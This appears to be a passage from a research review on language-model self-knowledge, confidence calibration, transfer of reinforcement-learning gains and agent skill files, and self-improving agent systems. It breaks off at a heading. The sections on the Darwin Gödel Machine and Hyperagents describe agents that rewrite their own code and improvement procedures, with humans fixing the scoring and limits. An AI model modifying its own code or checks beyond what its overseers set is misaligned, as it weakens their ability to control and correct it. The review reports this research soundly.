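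The models picked an option without writing out any reasoning. Their accuracy on a question was the probability they gave to the correct option. They had to predict this accuracy before answering, so they could not check a finished answer for faults. To train them, the researchers added a small set of extra weights and a probe, which is a simple formula that turns the network's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted both until the probe's output was close to the original model's accuracy.

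Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, a probe measured confidence instead, and the correlation was 0.73. It rose for every model and dataset. Some of this rise may come from the change of method, because a probe can pick up information that a model doesn't put into words. A probe trained on the unaltered network would have been a closer comparison.

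### Accuracy and consistency

The trained confidence turned out to follow two different things. One was accuracy. The other was consistency, meaning how concentrated the model's answers are on one option, whether or not that option is correct:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so consistency is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for a model that always picks the same option. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth:

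| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on Canberra, 1% on each other city | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each city | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on Sydney, 1% on each other city | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Suppose one model almost always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and another answers "Canberra" just as consistently. If confidence follows consistency, the two models will be equally confident, but if it follows accuracy, the first model's confidence will be low.

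On the medical test, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on questions it nearly always got right, but also on many it nearly always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below the chance level of 25%, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly showed the same contrast between arithmetic and the other subjects.

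### Near and distant questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the arithmetic test was closer to the training questions than the academic test was. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and on one-digit additions. The academic test covered philosophy, history and computer science, which have much less in common with training subjects such as physics and law.

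To check, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but switched to consistency on academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. So the models had to train on similar sums to follow accuracy on arithmetic, because nothing about arithmetic itself made accuracy easy to predict.

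The researchers also analyzed individual questions. They used another language model to convert each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar lists. They then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

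The models' confidence came to follow consistency early in training. On academic and medical questions it later came to follow accuracy as well, but only for the questions used in training. Yax and colleagues compare this later stage to an outside observer who has watched the model answer many questions and knows which topics it is good at. That knowledge is of little use on a new topic, but the model can use its spread of probabilities on any question. The result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, because consistency is an element that all the questions share.

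When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic and the effect of distance both almost disappeared. The consistency finding is therefore the more robust of the two.

### Errors that a model makes every time

The part of this self-knowledge that transfers is useful, since a capable model is usually right when its answers are consistent. But it doesn't help the model tell a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. A model relying on it would recheck the answers that vary between attempts and leave its most consistent errors alone, which would limit how much it could gain from revising.

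Other signals inside a network may do better. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 15 extra times and collected the errors that came back with the same meaning every time. They scored each detection method by how often it rated a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method based on agreement between answers scored 88% on errors that varied and 46% on errors that repeated. A probe of the model's internal state, trained on repeated errors in trivia, scored 73% on repeated errors in science. Some knowledge of consistent errors therefore carried over to another subject, although the probe was trained on that specific kind of error and judged finished answers.

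Adding a probe of a second model's internal state raised the score to 83%. Different models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time, Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of those questions. A second model is a form of external feedback, and it seems to provide some information the first one lacks.

The experiment by Yax and colleagues also used only factual questions and arithmetic. The answers included no written working that might have exposed a confident mistake, and the researchers had compressed the models to fit on a single chip.

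### Larger models and written reasoning

Larger models do not seem to make fewer consistent errors. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so a larger share of their errors were consistent.

Written reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, without changing their weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on graduate-level science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Disagreement between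 a reasoning model's answers is therefore a weaker clue to its remaining mistakes. But reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average.

Larger models trained to judge their confidence show the familiar pattern of large gains on tasks close to the training and small gains on more distant ones. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. GPT-4.1 mini's chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose by 17 percentage points on new questions from the same sources, and by 5 points on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions.

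The training did not even carry over between two ways of asking about confidence. Models that had learned to rate their confidence in a single answer got no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and the reverse was also true. Training on both tasks together improved the ratings in new subjects by another 3 points, though it made Llama slightly worse at the comparisons.

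These gains are weak evidence that a model can recognize mistakes it makes consistently. Steyvers and colleagues set the target confidence for each question by asking the model the question repeatedly, measuring how often its answers agreed, and looking up how often answers with that much agreement were right. A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would therefore have learned to be confident in that answer.

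It is less clear whether larger models have better self-knowledge in general. Liu and colleagues find that larger models usually judge themselves better, but the evidence comes from a few models on unrelated tasks. One study they describe found that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though the study tested only digit manipulation. Another found that leading models could predict their success at a task better than chance, but that familiarity with the task did not improve the predictions and reasoning models predicted no better than others.

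### Whether self-knowledge guides action

Knowing about a weakness helps a model only if it acts on that knowledge. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested both the knowledge and the action in 16 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters. The benchmark has 5,000 questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social judgement. It infers a model's confidence from both its statements and its behaviour, for instance by letting the model bet points on an answer, skip a question or use a tool.

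In one experiment, Wang used tasks that secretly required a skill from another domain. If self-knowledge transferred, a model that was poor at arithmetic should have been less confident on a task with hidden arithmetic. Across the 11 models tested, the average correlation between skill in the hidden domain and confidence on the task ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Even these low figures overstate the link, because Wang averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so chance alone would give a result above zero. In another experiment, models predicted how well they would do on tasks combining two domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right.

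The last experiment gave models two-part tasks in which they could answer each part themselves, use a tool or pass it on. Wang counted a confident failure when a model answered a part from one of its weak domains by itself and got it wrong. The averages for the 16 models were:

| Condition | Confident failures in weak domains |
|---|---|
| No information about past scores | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores in each domain | 60.5% |
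| It also gets an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program uses the scores to decide | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores changed nothing, and telling them to act on the scores helped a little. The large drop in the last row is partly due to the definition of failure, which excluded any part the program passed on, so a program that passed on everything would score zero.

A fairer measure is the share of parts that end up correct. Wang calculates that the program would raise this share from 37% to 47% with a helper who is right half the time. The program passed about half of all parts to the helper, and by the same figures, passing on a random half would have raised the share to about 44%. Most of the gain therefore came from the helper being better than the models on average, and the scores added about 4 points. Language models wrote the questions, and only one of the 16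 models was a leading commercial system.

Wang concludes that models have some knowledge of their limits but fail to act on it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a different weakness. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. They then saw each answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Their confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 16 percentage points on the measure that Tan and colleagues used. In Gemma 4, a probe of the network just after it had answered scored 94% at predicting the later decision but only 66% at predicting correctness.

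In Kumaran's experiment, the models' confidence matched their actions fairly well but was only weakly linked to whether their answers were right. Their decisions were still of some use, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Kumaran's models judged a particular answer, while Wang's had to apply a general record of their performance to a new task, which is closer to what an agent must do with notes about its past failures.

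Some evidence suggests that this knowledge can transfer. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Ackerman in which models playing a game could sometimes use their confidence in what they knew to choose a good move, without having to report that confidence. Wang gave models information and instructions only at the time of the task and did not train them to act on the information. But Wang cites work by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning partly closed a similar gap between what models knew and what they did.

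## Whether trained reasoning and written strategies carry into new domains

Revising an answer helps with later problems only if the system stores what it learned, either in the model's weights or in notes that the agent reads before a task. Changing the weights can affect everything the model does, while a note affects only the tasks for which the agent reads it.

### How reinforcement learning strengthens a habit

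Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the word choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

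The program rewards only the final answer, but this can still strengthen habits such as checking and backtracking. An attempt in which the model finds a contradiction and returns to an earlier step is more likely to reach the right answer than one in which it continues, so over thousands of problems the training makes such moves more common. The model must already make them occasionally, or there would be nothing to reward. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on how this training changes a network, cites evidence that the training may activate existing abilities more than it adds knowledge.

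If the theory of identical elements is right, these habits should help wherever a task has something to check. Substituting a solution back into an equation is much like running a program on a test case, but there is no obvious equivalent when deciding which legal precedent applies.

### Transfer between mathematics, code and other subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the gains from reinforcement learning spread by comparing 18 open models with the same models before that training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

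These averages are a poor basis for a general rule. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain they were trained on. The two largest gains, of 30 and 25 points, came from two models in the same family, and without them the average change in the trained domains would have been about −0.2. One of those two models lost 23 points in other domains, while the other gained 24. The models also differed in their training data and methods.

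Hu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment of their own. They took one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy on 40,000 problems from each domain, with the same settings each time. The results were:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Law, medicine, finance and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Improved | Improved | Got worse |
| Code | Weaker, less consistent transfer | Improved | Got worse |
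| Knowledge-intensive questions | Improved | Little change | Got worse |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between domains with similar patterns of reasoning, which fits the link between mathematics and code well. The last row is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that flexible reasoning about law or medicine includes the skills that mathematics needs, but the model trained on law and medicine questions got worse at answering them. Its training questions may have had too little in common with the benchmarks.

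The choice of starting model may also have hidden some transfer. That model had already learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it may have had the most general reasoning habits before the experiment began. When Hu and colleagues instead trained a Llama model on mathematics, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in the other two domains combined. The 1.4-point gain was small but statistically significant.

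### Why some studies find wider transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained only on mathematics by reinforcement learning also did well on tasks outside it. Models did not do so when they learned from written solutions by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. Fine-tuning also changed the models' internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, especially on questions that need little reasoning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens attempts the model already makes, while imitation shifts it towards someone else's way of writing.

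Another experiment measured accuracy after each of the two stages of training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that first imitated sample counterexamples to mathematical statements, then practised finding them through reinforcement learning, with a program checking each attempt. On school arithmetic problems, which were not in the training data, its accuracy was 83% before either stage, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning.

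The same model's score on a harder mathematics test rose from 13% to 65%, but much of this increase probably came from learning the right answer format. Imitation alone had raised the score to 55%. On the arithmetic problems, where the original model already used the right format, the total gain was only five points. A large improvement on a new benchmark can therefore be weak evidence that reasoning has transferred.

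The direction of transfer matters too. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum accuracy for models trained in one domain and tested in another. Training on mathematics raised the minimum in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning, but training on database queries lowered it for mathematics by 4.0 points. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found losses in law and medicine, perhaps because questions in those subjects often depend on facts that practice in mathematics can't supply.

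Training on less structured tasks may transfer more widely. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on problems with checkable answers to training on open-ended conversation, where another model scores the answers according to human preferences. With the same number of training prompts, conversation training also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on checkable problems improved reasoning, but conversation improved much less before levelling off. Mathematics and code may therefore be the usual focus more because their answers are easy to check than because training on them transfers widely.

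### Learning from tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, 2026) tested whether a system could produce its own practice material by running whatever a model writes. The system generates tasks, keeps the attempts that pass a check, trains a model to imitate them, and repeats. A separate test that no part of this loop can access measures whether the gains extend beyond the practice tasks.

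In the main experiment, models edited files with Vim, a text editor controlled by typed commands. A teacher model with 27 billion parameters wrote tasks from the Vim manual and supplied most of the solutions. A learner with 4 billion parameters then trained on them. The teacher wrote tasks in two ways:

- Section by section, it wrote a request and a solution for each part of the manual.
- Outcome first, it specified the files before and after an edit, found commands that turned one into the other, and only then wrote the request.

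The examination had 100 tasks written by people. In a typical one, the learner had to match the length of each underline in a document to that of its heading. Schröder trained three copies of the learner on each set of records and gave every copy four attempts at each task:

| Training material | Records | Records from the teacher | Attempts passed, of 1,200 | Tasks solved at least once, of 100 |
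|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-first tasks | 1,100 | 1,014 | 42 | 25 |
| Section-by-section tasks, all verified attempts | 3,359 | 2,699 | 22 | 10 |
| The same section-by-section records with requests shuffled | 3,359 | 2,699 | 0 | 0 |

The untrained learner passed no attempts and the teacher passed 62%. Outcome-first training did better with a third of the records, but its tasks were also harder, and the learner saw each record about twice as often. Schröder therefore doesn't attribute the difference to the order in which the teacher wrote the tasks.

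In the shuffled version, each record kept its commands but was paired with the request from a different task. Learners trained on it failed completely, which suggests that they needed to see how commands answered requests. Practice in Vim's format alone was not enough. However, the shuffled training also did harm. On new tasks from the system's own generator, these learners passed 9 attempts, compared with 133 for the untrained model, probably because they had learned to ignore requests. Familiarity with the format may still have contributed to the other learners' success.

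Gains were much smaller when the test was further from practice. Learners trained on all verified section-by-section attempts passed 62.5% of attempts at new tasks from the same generator, up from 11%. They gained less than two percentage points on the examination, about 4% as much. The outcome-first learners' examination gain was about a fifth of their practice gain.

An outcome-first learner also took 228 easier exercises written by people, and its success rate rose from 15% to 41%. Almost all of the improvement was on exercises that needed a single idea. Its success rate stayed near zero on exercises that combined several ideas. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this if the learner had picked up separate elements without learning to combine them. The result may somewhat overstate the gain, because Schröder tested only one trained copy, the one with the best examination score.

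In the Vim experiments, the only clearly established transfer came from training on records that were mostly the teacher's. A learner trained only on its own 660 successful attempts passed nothing on the examination, but Schröder excludes this result because too many attempts ended in technical failures. Its training set was also only a fifth the size of the full one. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model could benefit as much from its own successes, as the most capable model would have to.

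A second experiment had no teacher. The learner wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what they would print. An interpreter ran the programs, and the learner trained on the ones it had predicted wrongly. Over four rounds, accuracy on the examination rose from 5.1% to 13.2%, and from 1.4% to 4.6% on kinds of program the examiner had never used before. The interpreter could replace the teacher because it supplies the right answer, whereas the check in Vim shows only whether an attempt succeeded.

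The four rounds added 5.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.3 points, and the last two gains could be due to chance. In Vim, Schröder also found no clear examination gain after the first round. But an examination would need at least 720 tasks to detect later gains proportional to the improvement on practice tasks, so transfer may have continued at a level too small for this one to measure.

### Strategies stored as text

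An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. ReasoningBank, a memory system that Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested on web browsing and software repair, works in a cycle:

1. When a task arrives, the system searches for past tasks with similar descriptions and adds the notes from them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
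4. The system writes new notes for later use. Successes supply strategies, and failures supply mistakes to avoid.

Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. In one series of notes on finding a user's information on a website, the early advice to the agent was to look for navigation links. The later advice was to use search filters and compare what it found with the task's requirements.

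The notes raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests on a shopping site, the judge was right only 73% of the time, but simulating a more accurate judge made little difference unless it was perfect. Adding notes from failures to those from successes raised the agent's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

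The evidence for transfer to distant tasks is weaker. WebArena includes a few tasks that span several websites, and ReasoningBank improved all three models' results on them. But the percentages imply that there are only about 29 such tasks, so each model completed only one or two more. On Mind2Web, another benchmark, the share of correct steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 4.6 percentage points on new tasks, 2.2 on new websites and 4.7 in new domains. The agent still completed 1.6% of the new-domain tasks without a mistake, up from 1.0%.

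These tests may also involve nearer transfer than they appear to. The memory starts empty and fills as tasks arrive, so by the later tasks the agent may be using notes from the same website. A search for similar descriptions is also unlikely to connect tasks that look as different as the fortress and tumour problems.

Dedicated memory may not be the best way to use past experience. The blog review *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that on the CL-BENCH benchmark, leaving earlier work in the model's prompt worked better than any of the several memory systems tested. The best system captured only about a quarter of the learning available.

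### Skills written by people and by models

A skill file is a longer, more organised note that contains instructions for a class of tasks, and often scripts and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) pairs 87 professional tasks with skills from experts or public sources. The skills were not allowed to contain the answer to a particular task. They raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

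For three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills. A fresh copy of the agent then tried the task with them:

| Model and scaffold | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

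Models did worse with skills they had written themselves, partly for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the advice. In a selection of Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 agents never opened or mentioned the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up time that the agent needed for the task. Bad advice explained other failures. In a task that involved measuring vital signs by radar, the model's skill left out a cross-check that the experts' version included and set limits too loose to catch implausible results.

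The models also had little experience to draw on, because they could read the task and inspect its files but were told not to solve it. The comparison therefore tests whether a model can write useful advice before attempting a task, and provides much less evidence about whether it can learn from its attempts.

Systems that let a model revise its skills do better. *CoEvoSkills* (2026), which develops skills alongside a verifier, reports that with Claude Opus 4.6 its skills beat human-curated ones in 9 of 11 professional domains. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), skills written by one agent raised another agent's success rate from 37.2% to 51.9%, compared with 48.0% for human skills, a difference of about three tasks out of 75. The second agent used the skills on the same tasks the first had written them for, so the result shows transfer between agents, not to new tasks.

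### What happens to a skill on new tasks

A fairer test of learning uses different tasks for practice and testing. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested six methods this way on six benchmarks, using the same model throughout. Five of the methods repeatedly rewrote a skill after practice, and one wrote it only once. The test tasks were the same kind as the practice tasks, such as new spreadsheets after practice on other spreadsheets, so this was a test of near transfer.

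Of the 36 skills, 21 improved results on the practice tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Ten of the 36 made the agent perform worse on new tasks than it did without a skill. Some benchmarks had only about 20 test tasks, so a skill's score could rise or fall several points by chance.

The contents of the skills help to explain the losses. One skill included an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one. A later edit required the agent to always create one, which raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. An earlier edit to the same skill had added general checks, such as counting rows and columns, and raised the test score by 10 points. Other poor skills specified fixed column names or output files that should have depended on the task. So a broad rule can transfer well, but only if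 it applies to all the tasks.

People make the same mistake when they curate skills. Li and colleagues found that human-curated skills lowered success on 13 of their 87 tasks, often because they prescribed one elaborate method without saying when a simpler one would do. Long, comprehensive skills raised success rates by only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for shorter ones. Similarly, in the human studies, one statistical rule transferred better than general lessons in thinking.

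Piao and colleagues propose keeping only a guide to writing skills. Their system uses the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discards the skill. It edits the guide after failures, which is a more modest version of what agents do when they rewrite their own improvement procedure. The system beat the best existing method on all six benchmarks, by 4 to 23 points. But it could also check its work and retry once, so the guide may not account for the whole gain.

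An experiment with phone apps also suggests that fresh advice can be as useful as stored advice. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) tested an agent on 30 new tasks and compared it with an agent that had no skills but was allowed three attempts. The first agent found a relevant stored skill for 16 of the tasks and solved 12 of them, five more than the second agent. It found nothing relevant for the other 14, so it wrote new skills and solved 10, also five more than the second agent.

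### Carrying a skill into another domain

Few experiments test whether a skill from one domain helps in another. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built office tasks around invented company rules, such as which customers qualify for support. Each of five practice tasks revealed some of the rules, and five test tasks combined the rules in new ways. Agents wrote a skill either from the correct answers to the practice tasks or from three rounds of their own attempts, for which they saw only scores.

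Skills learned from correct answers worked best when the test used the same company's rules, raising scores by up to 16 points. Zhou and colleagues then moved skills between three domains: customer management, business planning and finance. Skills learned from correct answers lowered scores in five of the six cross-domain tests, by up to 5.0 points. Skills learned from scored attempts raised scores in three of the six, by up to 6.5 points, and never lowered them by more than 1.0 point.

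The comparison resembles the one between training a model's weights by imitation and by reinforcement learning. But each test had only five tasks, which the agents attempted three times, so differences of a few points could easily be noise. The invented rules of one company don't apply to another, so any real gain must have come from something else the tasks shared, perhaps how to search the databases or arrange the output.

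Other successes are also hard to interpret because the old and new tasks share an environment. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) describes an agent that built skills from six themes in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world for scientific investigations, and used them in two new themes. Success rates were lower in the new themes by 12.4 points with the skills and 14.4 points without them, so the skills helped slightly more in the new themes than in the old ones. But all eight themes belong to the same simulated world, so knowing how to operate in it would help in all of them.

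Transfer can also save time without raising the chance of success. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), two robot-controlling agents worked faster with a skill from a different task, but whether their first-attempt success rate rose depended on the agent. Such transfer would help a system improve itself faster, even if the limit on what it could achieve stayed the same.

### What counts as far for a broadly trained model

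Psychologists can call a reasoning test distant from a memory game because they know what the participants practised. A language model's training history is much harder to describe. If a model was trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, a question about contract law is far from those problems but may be close to thousands of legal documents in its pretraining data. Developers seldom publish that data in full, so outside researchers can't measure the distance directly.

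In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job that researchers usually give to specialised biology models. Although protein design seems far from conversation and programming, pretraining on scientific papers and code may have supplied most of the elements, leaving the model to combine them. To show far transfer, OpenAI would need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without the biology.

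Without such a comparison, the argument can become circular. A sceptic can explain a model's success at an unfamiliar task by supposing that its training included something similar, and explain a failure by saying that the task was too far away. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements has also been criticised as circular.

The skills in Li and colleagues' benchmark give indirect evidence about transfer. They raised success by 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain most where pretraining covered the necessary procedures poorly. This is plausible, but they inferred the coverage rather than measuring it, and the skills may have been better in some domains.

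Inventing rules is one way to test a model on material it hasn't already read. Zhou and colleagues' tests use the private conventions of a fictional company, which a model can only learn through practice. The rest of the task, such as reading a database, may still be familiar to the model.

Researchers can also train an agent from scratch. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which an agent moves nine pieces of different shapes and colours from a board into four buckets. The agent learns only whether the game accepts each move. A hidden rule might match colours to buckets or require a certain order. Because the agent starts with no knowledge, the researchers control everything it has experienced before it meets a new rule.

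Even in this simple game, the distance between two rules may depend on how the agent represents the board. Mathew and colleagues compare agents that receive a separate map for each colour and shape with agents that receive a list of whole pieces. Two rules might look alike in one format and different in the other, just as two problems can look alike to an expert and different to a beginner. But these agents have only played one game, so they lack the broad knowledge that makes distance so hard to judge in a language model.

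Broad training also makes far transfer less necessary. If practice in mathematics doesn't improve legal reasoning, developers can add legal problems. This requires good practice material and a way to score it. Some parts of research, such as judging whether an idea will look worthwhile in five years, provide feedback too late or too rarely to train on directly, so a system would need skills from other tasks to carry over.

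## Whether an AI agent can learn to improve agents in general

An agent that stores strategies gets better at its tasks, but people usually decide when it reviews its work, what it writes down and which changes it keeps. A system might also improve this learning procedure. If the better procedure worked in any subject, narrow transfer between tasks would matter less, because the system could learn each new subject faster.

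### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

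1. Select a parent. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Modify it. The parent reviews logs of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
3. Evaluate the new agent on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Archive it. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it becomes a possible parent, even if it scored worse than the agent that made it.

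Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, and a version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse.

The underlying model never changes, so all the improvement comes from the scaffold. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The measured gain was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, from 14% to 38%. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor a lucky one, so scores on the tasks that guide a search usually overstate the improvement.

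The new scaffolds also helped in other settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, with a rise from 20% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the scaffold from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% in the original scaffold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a later system of the same type, also reports gains on two programming benchmarks that were not used in the search. All of this is near transfer, since every test involved programming.

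There is some evidence that the agents also became better at making improvements, since gains tapered off early when the original agent wrote all the modifications. Zhang and colleagues argue that rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at it. This argument needs only near transfer, but it doesn't extend to other skills. An agent that learned to write better poetry probably wouldn't get better at editing its own code.

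### The argument for letting agents control their own learning

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that lasting improvement across many subjects requires agents to manage their own learning. They divide this ability into three parts: knowing one's abilities, the task and the available ways to learn; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating how well the learning went. Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport, who works out which existing strengths are useful, plans drills, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

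In most self-improving systems, people design these parts in advance and the agent cannot change them. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition and expect it to fail in two situations. The first is when the subject changes. For example, a procedure that relies on correct answers to mathematics problems won't work in a subject without answer keys. The second is when the agent outgrows the procedure, for example by becoming better at producing answers than at judging them.

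They also suggest why intrinsic metacognition could transfer widely. An agent that reviews its own learning looks at records of progress, which may be much the same whether it is learning to reason, navigate or handle objects.

The paper's evidence is thin. The paper compares three existing systems, including Voyager, an agent that explores the video game Minecraft. Voyager chose its own next tasks and did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, but it always learned from those tasks in the same way. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic testing and few if any systems changed how they learned.

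### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can make such changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system from the same lead researcher, a fixed, hand-written prompt turned each agent's logs into an instruction about what to improve. A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of that program, including itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

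The loop has the same four steps as before. The chance of selecting an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + offspring)

The midpoint is the average score of the three best agents so far. If it is 0.60, an agent that scores 0.60 and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that scores 0.50 and has no working offspring gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose the weaker agent. This prevents the search from staying with one successful agent and its descendants.

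The system can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and how many times it calls the model. It cannot change the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let it rewrite that rule too, starting from random selection. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the hand-written rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

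In the main experiments, the system worked on two subjects at once for 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole process five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The agents practised with a robot that had to walk forward. In the test, the robot had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The median test scores were:

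| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents significantly outperformed the version with a fixed meta agent, but not the customised older system. The editable meta agent therefore roughly replaced the work of adapting the older system by hand. The older system needed no adaptation for programming, where it scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, slightly above the hyperagents' 26.7%.

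### Transfer to grading mathematics

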